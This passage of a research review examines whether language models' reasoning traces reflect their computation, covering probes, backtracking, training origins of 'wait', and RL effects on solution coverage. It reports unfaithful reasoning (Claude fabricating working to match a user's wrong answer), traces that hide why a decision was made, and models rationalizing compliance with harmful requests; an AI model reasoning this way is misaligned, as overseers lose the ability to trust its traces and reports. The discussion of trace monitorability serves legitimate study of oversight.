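Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that fluent traces encourage false confidence. They cite their group's finding that people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. They recommend checking the solution rather than relying on the trace.

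Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that the text improves accuracy and may sometimes have a readable meaning, but deny that readers can count on it having one. They also exempt research on how the text helps the model from their criticism, and name *Thought Anchors* as an example. A sentence can affect the answer, as in the resampling experiments, and still mislead a reader about why the model gave that answer.

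However, maze models are weak evidence about what R1 does with its traces. A model trained from scratch learns only from its training examples, and if every trace in them comes from a different maze than the one it is paired with, training does not reward using the content. A large language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which later lines often follow from earlier ones. Its traces are also much harder to check, because there is no equivalent of the A* replay program for ordinary language.

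Experiments with pretrained models partly close this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after training Qwen3-8B on the mazes, though they warn that the model's unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which Llama and Qwen models were trained for question answering on traces with wrong intermediate steps but correct final answers. These models did better than models trained on correct traces. These results show that training text can be useful without being correct. Researchers still have to intervene on a finished model's trace to find out whether the model uses it.

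Kambhampati suggests that the text makes the right answer easier to retrieve, which he compares in Quanta Magazine to mumbling words to jog your memory. If he is right and 419,430 only helps the model retrieve the answer, changing it to 219,430 should rarely produce the answer 18. The forced answers in *Thought Anchors* give some indirect evidence against his view, since calculations shifted the model's immediate answer more than any other kind of sentence did. But a correct intermediate result might also help retrieval, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

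### Computation that has to be written down

The main reply to the sceptics is that a model has to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent statement of this view. Macar and colleagues rely on it when they argue that a model in a complicated situation has to state its goals and conclusions, because the computation is too long for a single pass through the network.

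Meaningless filler can apparently replace some readable traces, but not all. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Writing down intermediate results allows a longer chain of calculations, in which each needs the result of the one before. Extra dots only let the model do more calculations in parallel, because a pass has a fixed number of layers.

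On problems with long chains of dependent steps, the tokens have to carry intermediate results, which is a good reason to expect the traces to contain part of the computation that produces the answer. But it is hard to tell how many steps a given model can do in one forward pass, and therefore which problems are hard enough for this to apply. The intermediate results also need not be in plain language, since wording that looks irrelevant to a reader could in principle carry information for the model.

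Newer and larger models may also behave differently from the ones in these experiments. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the company's model reasons "like a human would." He pointed to the published reasoning behind its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics. But Quanta notes that OpenAI had published a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Without the original trace, outsiders can't test Bubeck's claim with any of these methods.

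## What the model has settled before it writes it

Editing a trace can show whether its words affect the answer, but not whether the network had reached that answer before writing them. To find out, researchers train probes on the model's hidden states. Unlike the probe described earlier, which estimated whether an answer was right, these probes predict which answer the model will eventually give. Researchers run the model on many questions and train the probe to predict each final answer from the hidden states in only the first part of the trace. If the probe also works on new questions, those hidden states contain information about the coming answer, although the model may not be using it.

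### Recall questions and science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for performative reasoning in the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and in gpt-oss-120b. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

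- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- A forced answer came from cutting the trace there and making the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour. It had instructions not to solve the question, and to name no option while the trace was still going through the choices neutrally.

The probe needed activations from many tokens to predict R1's MMLU answers well. Given only one token at a time, it was right 31.9% of the time, averaged over the trace, which is barely above chance. A version that learned which earlier tokens to weight most reached 88.0%. R1's answer apparently can't be read from the activations at every token.

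On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three began much lower and rose together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a "performativity rate", the average difference between how fast accuracy rises for the monitor and for the probe (or the forced answers).

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
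|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is high when the probe is accurate early and the monitor catches up over the course of the trace. It is zero when both improve at the same pace, even if the probe stays ahead throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore means that the text and activations gained information at about the same speed, though the text could still have left some information out. The contrast between question types is also much weaker for gpt-oss, whose rate on science questions is still about half its rate on recall questions.

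Two of R1's traces show the difference. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had put over 90% on R1's final answer before the first word of the trace, and its confidence didn't change. In the other trace, on a question about Python, the probe gradually reached 90% for an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers. The second trace also shows that a probe can put 90% on an answer that R1 later changes.

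Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Much of the text on easy questions seems to add little to accuracy. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even the traces that Boppana and colleagues call genuine contain a lot of unnecessary text.

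### Does backtracking mark a change of mind?

The data in *Reasoning Theater* support a weaker claim than its abstract makes. The abstract claims that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, which would make a "wait" a dependable sign that the model was really reconsidering.

Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every "inflection" in the traces, meaning a backtrack, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. They then separated the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout (215 of 522 for R1) from the rest.

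| Inflections per step | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about twice as common in the less confident traces, but they did not occur "almost exclusively" there. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 15% of its inflections came from traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The less confident traces didn't all contain large shifts, either, because a trace is counted among them if the probe's confidence dips to 89% once or stays at 60% throughout. Harder questions may also produce both lower confidence and more reconsidering, without one causing the other.

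Boppana and colleagues found no consistent relationship between shifts in the probability of a model's leading answer and when the model reconsiders. They counted a change of 20% from one step to the next as a shift. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA and reversed for gpt-oss. Other choices of window and threshold also changed the results substantially.

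So if a trace has many inflections, the model is probably unsure of the answer, but a reader can't take any particular "wait" as the moment the answer changed. This is compatible with the resampling experiments in the previous section, in which backtracking sentences did change final answers, because a decision to recheck can redirect the reasoning many steps before the leading answer changes.

### When a readable answer is not a settled one

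A probe can also succeed simply because the model is about to write the answer down. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in traces that had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate to be named was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The same kind of probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result.

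This probably doesn't explain the findings on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU, using a probe with access to the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. They changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* also point to early settling, without relying on a probe. But a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model has made a decision.

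Better evidence comes from changing the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an outside tool. Before the trace began, a probe could already rank cases that would end in a tool call above those that wouldn't, with over 90% accuracy. They then pushed the models' activations towards or away from a call, along a direction they found in the same way as the confidence direction described earlier. At the strongest setting, this flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way they pushed. Pushing along an unrelated direction flipped none.

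The traces often contained arguments for the new decision. In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under the push, it still wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but added that the user might want the volume tool anyway, and set the volume to 100. The argument was poor, and nothing in the trace would show a reader that the push had caused the decision.

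But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the model had settled beforehand. The early readout also matched the one at the end of the trace only a little over 80% of the time, so the trace may change some decisions. Not every such choice settles early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline through the first three quarters of the trace. Its ranking accuracy was 64% to 68% at those points and 97.6% at the end.

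Difficulty doesn't reliably predict which decisions settle early. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% inside the network and whether the text had mentioned it yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps, and agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42). Much of that correlation comes from ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces got 98.3% of those problems right, but the two checks agreed on only a third of its steps. A trace can therefore improve accuracy and still be a poor record of when the answer formed.

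Li and colleagues also report that the internal readout barely changed in 58% of the mismatched steps, which they describe as text written after the model had settled. That figure needs caution because in 85% of these cases, the readout had not locked onto the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. The text also counts as having reached the answer as soon as the right option appears in it, even if the model is only listing the choices.

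### Candidates that never reach the page

A network can also weigh options before it writes anything, as the looped model HUGINN-0125 from the first section does. It passes a question through two opening layers, repeats a block of four layers many times, and turns the result into word probabilities with two closing layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so the closing layers learned to work after any number of repetitions. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* uses this to decode the model's answer after each of 30 repetitions, without a probe.

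The test consisted of 260 four-option questions, each in 25 different orders. In a reversal, one option leads for at least three repetitions, then a different one leads for at least three, and the model ends on the later one. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first settled on "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". It took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated, and it never settled when no option was right. If the model is searching, the time it takes should depend on the options in this way.

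The claim that reversals help has weaker support. The 34% accuracy advantage comes from comparing cases with a reversal to cases without one, not answers before and after the same reversal. Only 52% of reversals ended on the right option. If the advantage is relative, the model was right about 39% of the time when it didn't reverse, so it did poorly on these questions either way.

Little of this applies to R1 or Qwen. These models run each layer once per token, and their middle layers weren't trained to produce answers, so researchers can only estimate the answer at those layers. They also write a word after every pass and must continue from it, whereas HUGINN can drop "fish" without the word ever appearing in its text. The study makes silent search in text-writing models more plausible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

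Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence from an ordinary language model, the 2024 chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, and diagrammed how these features influence one another on a given prompt. They then tested the diagrams by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

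Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word they had chosen, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. Claude was therefore holding at least two candidates without writing them out, and composing the line to reach one of them. These results don't show Claude trying out one candidate and rejecting it.

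In the other case, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer. It had to calculate 5 × cos(23423), and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The features show that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as if it were the value of the cosine. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5, which appeared to confirm the 4. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. On √0.64, which Claude can calculate, it worked out the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

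These results show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined.

### The argument that reasoning is latent

Some researchers conclude that the text is the wrong thing to study. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three possible sources of the gains from a long trace: the meaning of the text, the amount of sequential computation, and the path of the hidden states. If the gains come from meaning, editing the text should have the largest effect on the answer. If they come from computation, meaningless filler should work about as well. If they come from hidden states, commitments should often form before they appear in the text, and changing activations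 should change the reasoning even when the text is incomplete or misleading.

Wang argues that researchers should study hidden states by default, because traces often omit what drove an answer, activations often reveal it earlier, and interventions on activations can improve reasoning without any written steps. Some of this evidence comes from probes, so the objection from Han and colleagues applies to it. Wang concedes that few studies hold the amount of computation constant while changing only the text or only the activations.

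A more basic objection, raised in earlier sections, is that a chain of reasoning longer than the network is deep has to pass through the text. On long problems, the hidden and written reasoning are parts of the same process, so it makes little sense to choose between them. Wang partly accepts this and exempts tasks where success depends on explicit intermediate steps. Wang's position is most convincing for short problems, where a few forward passes may be enough.

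### Which reading fits which task

For questions that a model can answer from memory, the trace mostly writes out an answer the model already had at the start. The cosine example suggests that the same can happen when a calculation is beyond the model but the prompt supplies a result to aim for. Search in the text is more plausible where the answer becomes readable only as the trace proceeds, as with R1 on graduate-level science. Even there, a late answer shows only that the model needed the time or the text, not that it compared the alternatives it wrote about. There is clear evidence of silent search in a looped model and in small choices such as a rhyme, but none of these experiments shows R1 weighing whole plans without writing them down.

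How far an overseer can rely on a model's trace depends on how much computation the decision takes, not on how much is at stake. Deciding to call a tool or go along with a user's suggestion may take very little, so the model can make the decision before it writes its reasons. An overseer who can rerun the model can check for this by cutting the trace near the start and forcing a decision, or by removing the suggestion from the prompt. If the decision after two sentences is the same as after the full trace, the rest of the trace is weak evidence about why the model made it.

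Traces should be more informative on hard problems, but they may also be harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only correct final answers places no limit on how far a trace can drift from human language. In their experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn behaviour that training couldn't elicit from the base model. They also prove that limiting drift limits the best achievable reward, and suggest that keeping traces readable may therefore reduce performance. This suggestion is less certain than the proofs because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy the theorem by changing how it answers without changing the wording of its traces.

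## Where the search-like habits come from

A model can pick up backtracking and checking at several points in its training. Its pretraining text may contain them, since people sometimes write down their false starts. Developers may train it to imitate traces from another reasoning model. Reinforcement learning may also produce them. The "aha moment" seemed to show this, because R1-Zero had never been given example traces to imitate.

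*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already used "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers to 500 mathematics questions, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### How "wait" gets into a model

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) follows the word "wait" through the training of many open-weight models. The history is clearest for OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released versions from every stage.

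| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on the base model | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The word first appeared during mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which developers use a smaller, more selective set of texts. For OLMo-3, that set included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then made the word more common.

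Reinforcement learning rarely introduced "wait" in other models either. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't take its place. The exception was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in that base model after pretraining.

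Models learn to use "wait" much more reliably through imitation. Of 14 models that did not use the word before learning from reasoning traces, 13 came to use it often. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, seldom wrote "wait". It wrote "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens, so it may reconsider in different words.

These findings complicate the claim that base models already have the habits. Developers train some recent models on many reasoning traces before calling them "base", so these models' habits may come partly from other reasoning models. The test of DeepSeek-V3-Base can't show where the model's phrases came from.

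### Why one model improved and another stalled

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's habits before reinforcement learning matter. They looked for four habits: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate result to aim for) and backward chaining (working from the target towards the given numbers, for instance by looking for a number that divides the target).

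Gandhi and colleagues gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama. The researchers argue that this explains the gap in final scores, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in successful rollouts.

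To test this, they taught the models some habits before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown problems using particular habits, and each model learned to imitate 1,000 of these solutions. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two.

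Llama did as well after priming with examples that all ended in wrong answers as it did with the usual set, so it didn't need to see correct solutions. But a failed Countdown search can still show a solver trying a sum, comparing it with the target and moving on, so the experiment doesn't show that priming would work if the steps were meaningless.

Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with empty traces and with placeholder text as long as the real examples, and its score stayed at about 30% to 35%. These controls rule out length but not style, because neither contained phrases such as "this doesn't work" in places where they made no sense. All five sets of examples that taught particular habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether the other habits would work without it.

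The same approach worked with broader text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama again matched Qwen on Countdown. A control set with few of the habits, also rewritten by Qwen-2.5-32B, brought little improvement. However, the researchers had explicitly told Qwen-2.5-32B to include the habits in the first set, so Llama was learning partly from a stronger model's writing.

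Kou and colleagues' results limit how far the argument extends. If models can gain more than 40 points on mathematics while hardly ever writing "wait", they don't seem to need *explicit* reconsideration to benefit from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected format, since some base models score badly under the test prompts. Countdown is also unusual in rewarding trial and error so directly. Even there, Qwen later stopped writing remarks such as "280 which is too high", though it apparently kept searching, trying one combination after another until one worked.

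### Learning when, and learning how

If a base model has a habit but seldom uses it, training might mainly teach the model when to use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it on R1's traces. They ran both models on the same traces, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, they derived a backtracking direction in much the same way as the confidence direction described earlier, using hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack.

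Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's hidden states increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but only the reasoning model responds to it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues think the direction is only one part of the mechanism, because it does more than make "wait" more probable and is also active in much text without backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

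Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, went further and tried to make base models perform like reasoning models without retraining them. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, according to patterns in its hidden states. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then ran the two models side by side:

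1. Both models predict the next token from the text so far.
2. If they agree, the program writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state selects a category.
4. The program adds the vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, and the base model writes the token.

The base model generates all the text, while the reasoning model determines what kind of step to take and when. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, which scores about 61% on its own.

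| Reasoning model | Its training | Steered base model | Reasoning model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's traces | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems and several model sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning, but 11% for those trained only by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches new kinds of steps. A circuit analysis in the survey by Hu and colleagues suggests the same. Imitation gave a model many new attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

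The timing seems to matter. In a test of two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Steering at random positions made the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse than its base and closed only 28% of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model. But Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry more than a general kind of step. They also acknowledge that the low figure for imitation may mean their method failed to find suitable vectors.

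"When, not how" is therefore a reasonable summary for reinforcement learning on a base model, but a poor one for many well-known reasoning models, including R1, because their training also involved imitation. It also has little support for backtracking specifically, because the best evidence comes from the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, and the largest of them almost never writes "wait".

### How much backtracking to put in the examples

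If imitation can teach backtracking, developers have to decide how much backtracking to include in the training traces. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three small chat models on artificial traces with a fixed number of backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, a puzzle in which the solver must find the rule that transforms a row of cells. Each table entry lists final accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in that order.

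| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 94%, 92% | 39%, 39%, 38% | 14%, 12%, 10% |
| One | 87%, 92%, 85% | 70%, 59%, 63% | 0%, 21%, 23% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86%, 89%, 87% | 61%, 58%, 48% | 29%, 32%, 25% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 85%, 91%, 83% | 32%, 31%, 44% | 0%, 28%, 27% |

Examples with no backtracks worked best on Arc-1D, those with one worked best on Countdown, and those with five or ten worked best on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need examples with more backtracking. The Countdown result is convincing because it held for all three models. The Sudoku result is less clear, since the smallest model scored zero with both one and ten backtracks, which suggests unstable training. Other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern, since there are only three.

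The examples helped on Sudoku. Without them, the reward during reinforcement learning stayed at 0.1, the amount given for using the right format without solving the puzzle. This kind of training cannot reinforce correct solutions if the model never produces any.

However, these traces don't record real searches. For Countdown and Sudoku, Cai and colleagues inserted a set number of wrong turns into a known solution. A model could imitate these traces by always making one mistake and then recovering, whatever the puzzle. Reinforcement learning might turn this routine into real search, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether it did.

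Training on real traces can even reduce backtracking. In the quantum field theory experiments, Woodward and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased backtracking in correct attempts and reduced it in incorrect ones. When they instead trained the same starting model to imitate successful traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, backtracks per trace fell in both correct attempts (from 12.9 to 10.4) and incorrect ones (from 31.4 to 19.9), although the traces grew longer on average.

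Woodward and colleagues take this as a sign that imitation overrides a model's own habits of self-correction. Selection may also have contributed, because they kept only traces with right answers, and these tend to backtrack less. The model may also have picked up new wording from Qwen that their list of 13 corrective patterns doesn't catch. As with reinforcement learning, the mix of problems the model solved may have changed too.

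### A procedure or a style of writing

A model that has learned a search procedure should backtrack because of something in the problem. A model that has learned a style should backtrack wherever such phrases usually occur in its training text. Kou and colleagues test for this by giving a model the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and checking whether the model writes "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. They borrow two measures from research on perception:

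d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of flawed beginnings that trigger such a word, and F is the share of correct beginnings that do. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means the word better separates flawed beginnings from correct ones, and a lower c means the model writes it more readily. If the word were only a matter of style, H and F would be equal and d′ would be zero.

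In a made-up example, a model reacts to 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps before training, and to 90% and 50% afterwards. Its sensitivity (d′) rises from 1.1 to 1.3 while its criterion (c) falls from 0.3 to −0.6, so it detects errors better but also raises many more false alarms. Kou and colleagues found this kind of change in OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning. The model's "wait" is therefore partly a response to errors, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that it has found one.

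Noticing an error is only part of backtracking, so a further test is whether a model makes more attempts when it meets more dead ends. Models trained on traces that each contain exactly one backtrack would suit this test. If they had learned a procedure, they should backtrack more than once when a puzzle requires it.

Another test is to train on traces that sound right but belong to other problems, as in the maze experiments. Cai and colleagues included traces shuffled across problems among their training sets and report that reinforcement learning can still benefit from examples with the right format but incorrect content. Some of the benefit of example traces may therefore come from their format.

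Transfer to new subjects is better evidence that a model has learned a procedure, though it is not conclusive. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 Countdown traces, which contain hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems. Training on mathematics solutions without the exploratory traces raised these scores only to 17.0% and 40.3%. But Countdown traces barely improved the mathematics scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model. The traces may have prompted Qwen to use abilities it already had, and longer answers also let it do more computation.

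The habits can also spread to situations where developers don't want them. Ren and colleagues tested three models, and all three complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics traces. Training on the same problems and solutions without the traces had a much smaller effect. When responding to harmful requests, the models rationalized helping, for example by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of responses after training with traces and 31.0% after training without them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to look for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

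## Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the solutions a model can reach

Reinforcement learning makes some habits more frequent, as the previous section showed, and it raises the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Training might also make the model lose some solutions, if it comes to favour one approach and stops trying others. One attempt per problem can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers give the base model and the trained model hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare the results.

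### How a group of attempts changes the model

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the advantage formula in the first section. It compares each attempt at a problem with the rest of its group, which often has eight attempts, and makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. If right answers get a mark of 1 and wrong ones a mark of 0, and m of the G attempts in a group are right, the advantages are

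right attempt: √((G − m) / m)

wrong attempt: −√(m / (G − m))

If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect.

If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the marks don't change the model. This happens in 85% of groups (0.98⁸) when the success rate is 2%, but in only 6% when it is 30%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from give it the least feedback.

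Training can still affect performance on such a problem indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on other problems may teach a step that this one needs, but it may also strengthen an approach that fails here. As a made-up example, suppose a model starts 10% of its attempts at a problem by splitting it into cases, a fifth of those succeed, and nothing else works. Its success rate is 2%. If training on other problems mostly rewards algebra, and the share of attempts that start with cases drops to 1%, the success rate falls to 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts then drops from 99.4% to 40%, even though training never rewarded a wrong answer to this problem.

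### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The table shows pass@k averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
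| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better than the base model with up to six attempts and worse with seven or more. It is the better choice for getting a single answer, but the base model is better when a program can check 256 attempts.

The example assumes that training removed the second solution completely. If the trained model still found it once in 1,000 attempts, its average at k = 256 would be 0.61 and would approach 1 with several thousand attempts. A crossing therefore shows that some solutions have become rarer, but not that they are gone.

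### The experiments behind the dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in many models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. They used six problem sets and up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models typically caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

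Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model had solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. For the programming problems they list, the counts were 23 and 20, and one of the 20 was a problem the base model had not solved.

To follow the change over time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with eight attempts per group. The table gives results on 821 other problems from the same collection.

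| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came in the first 150 steps, while coverage barely changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Coverage also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, so poor transfer to new problems can't fully explain the decline.

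Yue and colleagues claim in their abstract that base models score higher whenever k is large, but some of their own results don't fit. They compared six training algorithms, and on the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the resulting models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model and three had a lower one. On MATH-500, all six were slightly higher. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, so they support neither a gain nor a loss. The evidence for narrowing comes from the models that other teams released and from the later steps of the longer run.

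Another claim in the paper is that the trained models' solutions were already in the base model. The main evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

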